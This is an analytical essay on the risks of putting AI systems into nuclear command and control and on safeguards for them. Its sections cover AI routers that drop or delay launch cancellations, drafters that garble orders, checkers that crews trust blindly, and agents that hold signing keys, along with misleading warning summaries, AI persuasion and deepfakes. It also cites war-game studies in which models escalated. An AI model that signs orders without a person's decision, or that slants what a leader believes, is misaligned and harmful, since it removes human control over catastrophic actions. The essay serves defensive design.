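A trusted display prevents this substitution. The signing device has its own screen, which no other computer can control, and generates the text on it from the data it is about to sign. The President would see "Option B" and could refuse. Making the President type the option's letter instead of pressing a button marked "approve" would be safer still. A President who wanted option A but did not look carefully at the small screen would type A, and the device would refuse to sign option B.

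A strike plan is too long to show on the device's small screen, and the emergency action message identifies it by a short code. To find out what the code means, the President would have to look it up in a printed list or rely on someone's summary. To guard against someone changing the plan behind the code, the device could include a hash of the full plan in what it signs, and headquarters could compare it with a hash of the plan that the crews have loaded. A match would show that the President had approved that exact plan, but not that the summary was accurate. That gap matters more if an AI system wrote the summary.

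An intruder could also reprogram the device itself so that its screen showed option A while it signed option B, just as the staff computer did.

### A chip that reports which software is running

Remote attestation can detect that kind of tampering from a distance. A security chip in the device calculates a hash of each program before it starts, then combines the hashes into a single value that changes if any of the programs is changed. To check the device, headquarters sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and the combined value with its own key, and headquarters compares the value with a list of approved ones. If an intruder had replaced the display program, the value would not match, and headquarters could reject any order from that device.

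A match shows that the device started with approved software, but not that the software is sound. A device will pass even if a programming mistake sometimes makes it display the wrong option. An intruder might also exploit a flaw to change what the program does after it has started, without changing the recorded value. This limitation is greater with an AI model, because the hash can confirm that headquarters and the device have the same model, but not how the model will summarise a new message.

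Headquarters also has to trust the chip. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the chip's key, or a thief extracted it, either could forge a valid report for a device running any software. Generating the key from physical irregularities, as Forden proposes for warheads, would remove the stored copy. But someone would still have to vouch that the matching public key came from a genuine chip rather than a program imitating one.

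Attestation also does not show who, if anyone, was using the device. The device could correctly report that it was running approved software while an aide held it or another machine operated its keypad. Designers could add a fingerprint check result to the signed report, but this would show only that the sensor had accepted a fingerprint. A human witness would still have to confirm that the President was awake, had read the screen and was free to refuse.

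## When an AI system carries, filters or drafts the orders

Suppose the President has read a launch order on a trusted display and signed it on a device that nobody has tampered with. The order still has to reach a crew, who may be in a submarine thousands of miles away, and an AI system might handle it on the way.

There is a good case that putting an AI system between the leader and the crew hardly matters. The leader's device signs the order, and the crew checks the signature. If a relay changes the order, the signature no longer matches and the crew rejects it. If the relay invents an order, it has no valid signature to attach. The crew doesn't need to trust the relay or even know what it is. Engineers call this end-to-end protection. Online banking depends on it because payments pass through other people's equipment.

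Greater capability does not help a relay forge one-time tags, because no amount of computing power can weaken them. A capable enough system might find a way to forge signatures, whether or not it was the relay.

The argument has four premises:

1. The relay has no key and cannot get anyone else's device to sign for it.
2. The signed text is what the leader meant.
3. The crew makes the check itself.
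4. The order arrives.

In the American chain, the launch crew does not seem able to check for itself that the President gave an order. Arms Control Wonk points out that the code the crew compares is not the President's, so the crew can confirm only that headquarters sent the order. It relies on the officers between the President and the crew to confirm that the President gave it. If an AI system took over those officers' work, the crew's code would protect the order only after the AI system had finished with it.

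There is no public evidence that any country uses a modern AI system to carry, draft, check or sign nuclear orders. Major General Neuman only expressed a hope that AI could choose an order's path. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, on the same panel, said that AI in NC3 would need "robust testing, validation" and oversight, TWZ reported. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points. The closest thing to a current programme is the cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

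### A router that decides what arrives first

A router can affect an order without changing its contents. It chooses which link carries a message and which message goes next. Suppose a slow link to a submarine carries one message a minute and 20 are waiting. If a launch order is useful only within ten minutes, moving it from third place to fifteenth has the same effect as deleting it. The order is still genuine, as are the other messages in the queue, so their authentication tags will still pass verification.

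Some routers also filter messages and can discard them. Software that defends a network has to do this to stop traffic that looks like an attack. A filter trained on peacetime traffic has no real launch orders in its training data, so it might flag one as suspicious because it is so unusual.

Hays rates automated message routing as a medium risk because it could create bottlenecks or accidentally isolate a command post. Rerouting could also leave out a key decision-maker, and authority would in practice pass to whoever was still connected. Hays reserves the high rating for uses that could have catastrophic or irreversible consequences. A medium rating seems fair for delays to most messages, but too low for delays to a message that cancels a launch.

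### A drafter that writes down what the leader said

A drafter turns the leader's spoken decision into a formatted order. Suppose that at 11 p.m. in Washington in January, the President says, "Option 14, at six, unless their forces pull back." Military messages usually give times in Greenwich Mean Time, which is five hours ahead of Washington in winter. If the drafter writes 06:00 without converting it, the missiles will launch at 1 a.m. Washington time, two hours after the President spoke instead of seven. If the format has no space for conditions, the order will omit "unless their forces pull back."

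The trusted display would show "14, 06:00", which would look right. The President would sign, and the signature would prove that the President's device approved that text.

A read-back before signing could catch both mistakes. An officer would look up the formatted order in a printed book and say in ordinary words what it would do: "One airfield, two hours from now, no conditions." The officer has to work from the order itself, because an explanation written by the drafter would probably repeat the same misunderstanding.

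A human drafter could make the same errors, and either a human or an AI could ask what the President meant by six o'clock. But investigators can later question an officer who heard the conversation, and an AI would be a poor substitute for that witness.

### A checker that displays "valid"

At the receiving end, an AI system could examine the order and show the crew the word "valid". The crew would then be trusting a display instead of checking the signature. An enemy could forge an order by corrupting the AI system, without breaking the code.

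People are not good at catching the mistakes of a machine that is usually right. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation made more mistakes. They missed problems that the system did not point out, and followed its advice even when their training suggested that the plane was at risk. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews made the final decision to fire but accepted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

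Those crews had to identify aircraft, which is much harder than comparing two codes. A launch crew could easily repeat the comparison and catch a mistake by the checker, but only if the crew kept repeating it after years of seeing the checker get it right.

An ordinary program can check a message by repeating the tag calculation and seeing whether the result matches. An AI checker might instead estimate how likely the message is to be genuine from its timing, route and wording. Hays thinks that advanced verification systems might improve authentication and anomaly detection, but warns that an enemy could mislead them. Such estimates would also produce false alarms. If a crew received ten genuine messages a day and the checker wrongly rejected 1 in 1,000, it would reject one about every 100 days. Crews might then learn to ignore the warnings because, as Horowitz and colleagues note, people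 lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same kind of mistake.

Congress wrote in Section 1638 that AI should not compromise the checking of orders, but the section may carry little weight. Its heading, as given in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase that normally marks an opinion without legal force.

### An agent that can sign

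An AI agent is a system that can act on its own over many steps. If a government gave one the authority to sign launch orders, its orders would pass every check the crew could make. If the agent had its own signing key, the crew could at least see that the agent had signed. If it shared the President's key, nobody could tell from the message whether a person had been involved.

Giving the agent a smaller role might not help much. Suppose it holds one share in a two-of-three threshold scheme and two officers hold the others. Either officer can then unlock the weapon with only the agent's help, so the scheme does not require two people. Instructing the agent to sign only after the President agrees has a similar weakness, because the agent has to judge whether the President has agreed, and a faked voice or an ambiguous sentence might mislead it.

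Shanahan warns that enforcing limits on what advanced agents must not do will be far harder than directing them towards particular tasks. That is a good reason to withhold the signing key from an agent altogether, rather than rely on it to follow an instruction not to use the key. An agent without the key cannot sign anything itself, but it might get another device to sign for it. The device that holds the key should therefore require a physical act by a person and should never sign a request automatically.

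| Role | What authentication still guarantees | What it no longer shows | Safeguard that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The orders that arrive are genuine | Whether every order arrived, and on time | Scheduled signals, and channels that the router does not control |
| Drafter | The leader's device signed this text | Whether the text is what the leader meant | A fixed format, and a read-back by a person before signing |
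| Checker | Very little, because the crew sees only the checker's answer | Whether the signature really matches | A simple separate device, and a comparison by eye |
| Signing agent | Someone or something used the key | Whether a person decided | No key for the agent, and a device that needs a person's physical act |

### A launch order and its cancellation

At 14:00 the President sends message 41, which orders a submarine to launch at 14:30. At 14:12 officers discover that the warning behind the order was false, and the President signs message 42, which cancels the launch. The router has already delivered message 41, but it holds back message 42 because it wrongly classifies the link as compromised by an enemy. At 14:30 the crew has one valid, unexpired order with the expected serial number, so they launch.

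The crew did nothing wrong. The President really did give the order, but had withdrawn permission 18 minutes before the launch.

Better authentication would not have helped. Suppose that on another day the President gives the same order and never cancels it. On both days, the crew has only message 41 at 14:30. Any check is a calculation on what the crew has received, so it gives the same result on both days, and the crew cannot use it to tell the two days apart. Serial numbers would not have revealed the missing message either, because a gap shows only when a later message arrives, and message 42 was the last one.

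Cancellation matters most when there is time between the order and the launch. Land-based missiles can launch too soon for anyone to change the order, but submarines need longer, an order can set a later launch time, and headquarters can recall bombers in flight. According to Shanahan, the function that American doctrine calls force direction covers the "termination" of nuclear operations as well as the use of nuclear weapons. But public accounts describe the message that orders a launch in far more detail than any message that cancels one.

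### Making a missing message noticeable

If the crew sent a signed receipt for each message, headquarters would notice at 14:15 that nobody had acknowledged message 42 and could try another route. But the crew would still not know about the cancellation, and a submarine that transmits a receipt may reveal its position. Hays explains that American missile submarines stay submerged and listen for low-frequency signals that can pass through seawater.

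Receipts also get lost. Computer scientists have proved that no fixed exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that headquarters and the crew will always agree on whether the launch is going ahead. If any such exchange worked, there would be a shortest one. Its last message might not arrive, and the sender wouldn't know, so both sides must already be able to agree without it. But then an exchange without that message would also work, so the original wasn't the shortest.

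An expiry time limits how long an old order stays dangerous, but it would not have stopped this launch, because an order for 14:30 has to be valid at 14:30. Headquarters could instead require a fresh confirmation, signed after 14:25. It could then cancel the launch by not sending one. A router that blocked every message after 14:12 could not cause a launch, because it would block the confirmation too.

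Scheduled signals would let the crew notice when a message was missing. Suppose headquarters broadcasts a short signed signal every ten minutes, giving the time and the number of the latest message. The 14:20 signal gives the number 42, but the last message the crew received was 41, so it waits and listens for 42. The router cannot change 42 to 41 without invalidating the signature. If it blocked the signal as well, the crew would notice at 14:20 that none had arrived. Better still, each signal could list the orders that remain in force, so that the crew would not need message 42.

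Regular signals also test the path before anyone needs it. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, an engineering analysis of how the United States would launch its land-based missiles, describes a faulty circuit board at a launch site that would have prevented a launch if an order had come. Signals used to test an AI router should look like real orders from the outside, because the router might otherwise treat the two differently.

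Sending a message over several channels makes it more likely to arrive only if the channels fail independently. Suppose headquarters cancels a launch order over four channels, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four will fail only 1 time in 10,000. But if one AI router manages all four channels and has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly withholding the message from all of them, the chance that nothing arrives rises to about 1 in 100, roughly 100 times as high. Using four routers would not solve this if they all ran the same AI model, because they might all make the same mistake.

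### What a crew should do in silence

With scheduled signals, the crew would know that its link had gone silent, but not why. The cause might be an enemy attack that destroyed the transmitters, radio disruption from nuclear explosions, jamming, a broken antenna or a routing error.

Whether a fault or an attack is the more likely cause of a silent link depends on the circumstances. Suppose a fault silences the link on one day a year, and the chance in any year of an attack that does the same is 1 in 1,000. Then faults cause about 999 in 1,000 silences. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100 each day. If faults are no more common than before, the chance that an attack caused a given silence is then nearly four in five.

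But jamming and unfamiliar traffic might also make an AI router fail more often. If the router had a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a crisis day, the chance that a silence meant an attack would be only about 1 in 11. A commander would need to know how often the router fails in a nuclear crisis, and nobody can measure that in peacetime.

A government must decide in advance what a crew with a valid order should do if it hears nothing more. The two simplest rules are to launch unless a cancellation arrives and to launch only if a confirmation arrives.

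| What happens | Launch unless cancelled | Launch only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The President keeps the order, and the link works | The crew launches, as intended | The crew launches, as intended |
| The President keeps the order, and the link fails | The crew launches, as intended | The crew wrongly holds fire |
| The President cancels, and the link works | The crew holds fire, as intended | The crew holds fire, as intended |
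| The President cancels, and the link fails | The crew wrongly launches | The crew holds fire, as intended |

Suppose the President cancels 1 order in 10, and the link fails 1 time in 5 regardless of what the President does. Launching unless the order is cancelled causes a mistaken launch 2 per cent of the time. Waiting for confirmation wrongly prevents a launch 18 per cent of the time. Waiting goes wrong nine times as often, but it is still the better rule if a mistaken launch is more than nine times as bad as a missed or late one.

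Holding fire until a human confirms the order is probably the right rule for a first strike, or for a submarine that can survive for weeks, because headquarters can send the order again tomorrow but nobody can recall a missile. The rule is harder to defend for land-based missiles that an incoming attack may destroy within half an hour, because there may be no second chance to launch them. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept more risk from automation. Those countries would presumably also be the most reluctant to hold fire when no confirmation arrives.

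Loss of contact can affect whether weapons are launched, even when no order has arrived. An American review at the end of the Cold War recommended that STRATCOM, rather than the submarine's commander, hold the combination to a safe aboard each Trident submarine. This made an unauthorised launch less likely, but also made it harder for a submarine that had lost contact to fire, according to Arms Control Wonk. Britain's letters to its submarine commanders and the Soviet Perimeter system take effect only when leaders are out of contact. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything like the British letters.

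Where silence can lead to a launch, even a relay without a key could help cause one by withholding the messages that show the government still exists. A system that holds fire when it receives no messages avoids this danger, but a faulty relay could then leave part of the force unable to receive launch orders without anyone noticing, unless headquarters receives acknowledgements.

### Safeguards for the order path

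A fixed message format limits the errors a drafter can make. If an order contains only one of 40 options and one of six launch times, there are 240 possible orders, and engineers can test how the system handles every one, which they could not do with free text. A fixed format also leaves no space for a sentence that another AI system further along might mistake for an instruction. However, a President may want something that the format cannot express. In that case the software should refuse to write an order and tell the officers why, because the nearest available option might be badly wrong.

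The programs that sign and check orders should be small and ordinary, because engineers can examine a short program line by line. Ordinary software can still fail. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line, and a system that relies on launch and expiry times could have similar faults. Horowitz and colleagues think error-free software is realistic only for very narrow uses. Their example is the space shuttle, whose software had about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers a great deal of work. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. A program that only checks a signature can be far shorter than either. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* recommends a similar approach for chips, with a simple design, a mathematical proof that it meets its requirements, and independent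 teams to check the proof.

A rule that bars AI from handling launch orders would need to define AI. Horowitz and colleagues count older systems that follow hand-written rules as a kind of AI, and say that nuclear operations have used them for decades. It would be clearer to ban any program if engineers cannot establish in advance how it will respond to a given order.

Checks by people are harder to attack remotely. The same engineering analysis reports a view that launch-site procedures are "fairly robust" against new cyber threats because people carry them out, the steps rarely change and most of the checking is physical. This is only modest evidence, since the view comes from a workshop whose participants spoke anonymously. The analysis treats the communications that lead to the site as a greater concern, because an enemy might block or fake a message there.

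People cannot do all the checking themselves. Two officers can compare a short code by eye, but the code works like a fixed password, so a match does little to verify the text of the order. Checking a strong tag requires arithmetic with 39-digit numbers. Multiplying two of them by hand takes 1,521 single-digit multiplications, and a real order might need several rounds. A sensible compromise would be for the officers to compare the codes by eye and check the tag with two simple devices from different makers.

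The most important safeguard is to give AI systems no keys. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a broader rule, under which a model may produce advice but can never directly trigger an action with serious consequences. The paper offers a design and no experiments, but withholding keys is one of the few ways to enforce such a rule without relying on the model's behaviour.

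A person should sign cancellations as well as launch orders. If an AI system held a key that could only cancel launches, an enemy who gained control of the system could still cancel every genuine order, and a country that feared this might tell its crews to ignore cancellations.

Wei and Shu also want the state to control which version of a model it uses, because a supplier's update can change how the model behaves. Tests of a router's old version may not apply to the new one. The state would also need a fallback, such as a fixed list of routes, for when the model is unavailable. Wei and Shu point out that a system that stops when it loses its model may be safer than one that carries on unchecked, but will be fragile if nothing can replace the model.

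### Getting orders through a damaged network

The best objection to these restrictions is that they could stop real orders from arriving. In a nuclear war, explosions, jamming and cyberattacks could disable much of the network within minutes. Horowitz and colleagues think automation could help deliver launch orders when communications are poor. Hays says AI tools could detect disruptions and find new routes faster than human operators could. This would help cancellations get through as much as launch orders. If banning AI routers made links fail more often, crews would make more mistakes, whichever rule they followed when no message arrived.

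Neuman wanted AI to identify the fastest and most secure path because an enemy may have compromised some of the others. That is a strong reason to use AI to find routes, but a weaker reason to let it choose a single route. If headquarters has encrypted and authenticated an order, an enemy who has compromised a link cannot read or alter it. The enemy can still delay or drop the order, and perhaps learn that headquarters has sent something, but those are mostly reasons to use other links as well. Launch orders are short, and according to Hays the United States already sends them over several kinds of radio and satellite link at once.

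Suppose four links each have an even chance of surviving an attack. An order sent on all four has a 1 in 16 chance of failing to arrive. If an AI router instead sent the order only on the link it judged best, and chose well enough to cut that link's chance of failure to 1 in 10, the order would still fail more often than if it went out on all four. But if the router found two more such links and headquarters used all six, the chance of failure would fall to 1 in 64.

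The AI system should be able to add routes for a message but not remove any. Headquarters would send every order and cancellation over all the usual channels, using equipment that the AI system cannot control, and the AI system would send extra copies wherever it found a working link. It could still do harm by clogging a slow channel with copies, so engineers would have to limit how much of each channel it could use. On the slowest links to submarines, there may be no room for extra copies. A fixed rule that sends cancellations first would be safer there than letting a model decide which messages go first.

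Military exercises could test whether an AI router loses cancellations of launch orders. Staff would send practice launch orders, each followed by its cancellation, while other teams jammed links and shut down equipment. Staff would then count how often a crew received only the launch order, with and without the AI router. An exercise that measured only how quickly launch orders arrived could give a high score to a router that loses cancellations.

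## When an AI system shapes what the leader believes

Suppose officers report that 200 missiles are on their way to the United States when there are none, and the President orders a launch because of that report. Every safeguard on the order path still works. The President reads the order on a trusted display and signs it while an aide watches, and the crew's check succeeds.

Authentication cannot detect that an order rests on a false belief, because a signature covers only the text of the order. The information behind the order comes from satellites, radars, intercepted messages and years of intelligence reports, and no leader could read more than a tiny part of it in ten minutes. Software and analysts discard most of it, interpret the rest and pass a few sentences upwards. An AI system that does some of this work can influence whether the President orders a launch without holding a key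 or handling the order.

All six claims about a human decision could be true of this launch, because none of them concerns whether the leader's information was correct.

### How people recognised false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The National Security Archive recounts that the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when NORAD reported a false alarm. The apparent cause was a routine test on an overworked computer system, which had treated a drill as a real attack. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. By most accounts, its officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that the stations had detected no missiles.

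Similar alarms followed on 3 and 6 June 1980, and investigators traced them to a faulty computer chip. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on 6 June, records that some bomber crews started their engines. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter to expect more false alerts but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

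On another evening in Carter's presidency, sensors correctly detected two missiles that the Soviet Union had launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, but officers did not immediately know where they would land. Such launches were not unusual, but the area where one of the missiles might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called an emergency conference, and the President's airborne command post began to taxi. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended five minutes later, once officers had established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

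Stanislav Petrov had less information in 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The system had already automatically alerted the general staff, and Petrov judged the alert false in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, and he knew the system had flaws. In an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said, "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was."

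The lack of confirmation from ground radar also influenced Petrov. But radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so at that moment it would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. The lack of a radar detection became strong evidence against an attack only once enough time had passed for radar to detect any missiles.

### What a 99 per cent accurate alarm means

Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. These numbers are only illustrative. Over 10 million days, they would produce the following results:

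| | Alarm | No alarm | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. That is a thousand times the chance on an ordinary day, which is high enough to justify waking people up to check but far too low to justify a launch.

Suppose an AI system reduces the alarm to one line for the President: "Attack detected, 99% accurate." The figure is correct as the share of attacks the system detects, but most people would read it as the chance that missiles are on their way. A better line would be "Alarm. On ordinary days, about 99 in 100 such alarms are false."

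The same alarm indicates a higher chance of attack in a crisis than on an ordinary day. If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100 before the alarm, the chance after the alarm is about 91 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, which is a judgement about politics and intelligence. If an AI system has already included the crisis in its estimate of 91 per cent, a President who raises that estimate because tensions are high will count the crisis twice.

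Details that a summary omits can change the result just as much. Suppose only 1 real attack in 50 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Learning that the warning shows five missiles then reduces the chance of attack in the crisis from 91 per cent to about 29 per cent. If software had told Petrov only that it had detected an attack, he would not have had his best reason to doubt it.

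A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. On ordinary days, a second alarm from such a system with the same error rates raises the chance of attack from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. But if half of the first system's false alarms come from a fault that also triggers the second, two alarms raise the chance to only about 2 per cent. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data before anyone saw them could introduce such a fault, and the President might still hear that two kinds of sensor agreed.

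### How soldiers treat a machine's advice

Two studies from 2026 tested how people in the military respond to AI advice, and neither found that they simply obey it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. They gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

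The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were about 18 and 8 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

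The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but the result suggests that a false assurance about a warning system could mislead trained officers. The comparison between the cadets and the public is limited because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets may also have kept their original answers because they were confident, not because they distrusted the AI. The design could not measure what happens when a system misses something and people fail to notice because no alarm sounds.

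*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants were averse to the AI, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what seems to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, but the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky found no evidence of over-reliance, but warns against concluding too much from a single study.

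Being more willing to accept a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is right. Distrusting a system when it is correct can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

These findings seem to conflict with the behaviour of the Patriot crews who trusted faulty radar in 2003. Experience with the system may explain the difference. The cadets worked with an unfamiliar adviser for a few minutes, while a warning officer might watch a system give correct answers for years. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people over-relied on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A very good warning system could therefore leave its users less prepared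 for its rare mistakes.

Evidence about senior officers is thinner. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when its use was non-lethal and precise, and when there was some human control and international oversight. The survey measured stated trust and did not test whether officers would notice a wrong warning. The European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to the nuclear setting with a workshop and a prototype simulation of crisis decisions that gave participants uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs.

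### An AI adviser that argues its case

A leader might also discuss a warning with an AI system, which could then persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by about 13. In a later experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

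The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making more false claims.

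Several differences make it hard to apply these results to a President. The participants were online volunteers with nobody to consult, while a President would have generals on the line who could object. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, which a warning system should not have, although an intruder might add them. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than a President might have for the whole decision. The AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it did not disappear. A President may know a lot about a rival's politics and still be unable to judge a satellite reading. The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants months later, but that would be too late to affect a launch decision made in minutes.

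The experiment with the slower AI suggests that if an AI takes part in a crisis briefing at all, it should give short answers, and officers should have time to challenge each one before the next.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to follow an AI's advice against it. This is plausible, and a President might well ignore an AI that recommended a strike. But self-confidence offers little protection when the AI supplies the facts a leader needs. A leader who would never let a machine decide whether to launch may readily accept its count of incoming missiles.

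The danger is greater if the system also ranks the President's options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier simulations in which most AI models escalated conflicts, and a war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The models' choices also changed with details of the scenario. These studies tested models that made decisions themselves, so they do not show how a human would respond to the models' advice, but they suggest that staff should not assume a model's first option is a neutral starting point.

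### Fabricated evidence about an adversary

An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could create false evidence to show the leader. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) gives two examples from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023 another fake led people to believe that President Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. The article warns that a more extreme fake could convince a nuclear-armed leader that a first strike had begun. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to and promoted AI-generated images online.

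A fake video alone is unlikely to pass for a missile attack, because the satellites would show no launches. It could do more harm by making a false alarm believable. Suppose a fake recording of a rival's leader convinces the President that the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 100,000. If the warning system from the earlier example then gives a false alarm, a President who reasons correctly from the false estimate will put the chance of attack at about 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

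Signatures offer limited help. A government could sign its leader's public statements, which would make an unsigned statement suspicious. But a forger could present a fake recording as a leak or an intercepted phone call, which nobody would expect the speaker to have signed. Analysts would have to ask who recorded it, how they obtained it and whether troops were moving. An AI summary can hide the answers. For example, if 40 websites repeat one fake video, the system might report 40 sources.

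Good fakes also give leaders a reason to reject genuine evidence. If a rival's leader explained in a genuine video that a missile launch was an accident, the President might not believe it.

### Five people who read the same summary

Requiring more people to approve a launch seems an obvious safeguard, but five people who each miss 1 error in 10 reach the figure of 1 in 100,000 only if their mistakes are independent. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how each check failed at Minot, the North Dakota base from which the live warheads left for Louisiana in 2007:

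- Handlers were supposed to compare the missiles with a schedule, but it was out of date.
- The ground crew moved the missiles before the inspection had finished.
- The ground crew did not look through the glass portholes to see whether the warheads were real.
- The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them.
- The navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles.

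A small change to the calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that on nine days in ten everyone is careful, and each person misses 1 error in 100. On the tenth day everyone is careless, and each person misses 91 in 100. Each person still misses 1 error in 10 on average. But the chance that all five miss the same error is now about 1 in 16, because they tend to miss errors on the same days.

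An AI summary can lead several careful people to make the same mistake. If it omits that the sensors detected only five missiles, the President, the Secretary of Defense and the head of STRATCOM will all lack that information. They may then take one another's agreement as confirmation, although none of them has separate evidence. The rule Betts and Waxman proposed for a first strike, which requires certification from two officials, has the same limit. The officials could stop an unlawful order or an erratic President, but if they had read the same wrong summary, they might certify a strike based on it in good faith.

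### Checking the information behind an order

A sensor could sign its readings, just as a President's device signs an order. Computers further along could then reject any reading that someone had invented or altered. Signatures would have helped with some past alarms but not others:

| Alarm | What caused it | Would signatures have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Data from a drill reached the live screens | Probably, if drills used a different key |
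| June 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted messages | Probably, if NORAD had also signed the messages it sent on |
| Kuril Islands launch | Officers did not yet know where real missiles would land | No, because the readings were genuine |
| September 1983 | A satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | No, because the satellite would have signed its own mistake |

A sensor's signature on a reading does not cover what an AI system later writes about that reading. The system could attach a list of the signed readings it used, so that analysts could see what it left out. They would still have to judge whether it interpreted the readings correctly.

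Raw data would help analysts more than the President, who probably cannot interpret an infrared image. A few plain facts could help a President: how many missiles the sensors detected, which sensors detected them, and which others should have detected them by now. Officers should get these facts directly from the sensor stations, as they reportedly did in 1979, because an AI system that had misinterpreted the warning might also choose the wrong facts.

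A separate team could analyse the warning and report its conclusion before seeing the AI's. Suppose the team and the AI each catch 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If their errors are independent and the government treats a warning as confirmed only when both agree, false alarms fall to 1 day in a million, but only about 98 per cent of real attacks are confirmed. However, the errors would not be fully independent. In 1983, both would have received the same false satellite reading, and two AI models trained on similar data might misread it in the same way.

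Uncertainty tends to disappear as a report moves upwards. A sensor operator might write "possible launch, low confidence", an analyst might shorten it to "possible launch", and an AI system might turn that into "launch detected". A fixed format could prevent this by giving the confidence level its own field, which nobody further along could delete. It should list the system's false alarm rate separately from the analysts' estimate of how likely an attack was before the alert, because a single figure such as 91 per cent would hide how much it depended on that estimate.

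Shanahan recommends that US leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would be difficult to enforce, because an analyst might quote a conventional intelligence report without knowing that an AI system had written part of it. Shanahan wants officials to map the routes by which AI-written text can reach these assessments and test them now, since there may be no time to ask about sources in a crisis.

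More time to decide is probably the best remedy, because all the others depend on it. The eight minutes NORAD took in 1979 would use up most of the time a President might have, and a President who could wait for the ground radars would have much better evidence. A government can gain that time by relying on submarines and other forces that would survive an attack, so it need not launch before incoming missiles land. However, it might then lose its land-based missiles.

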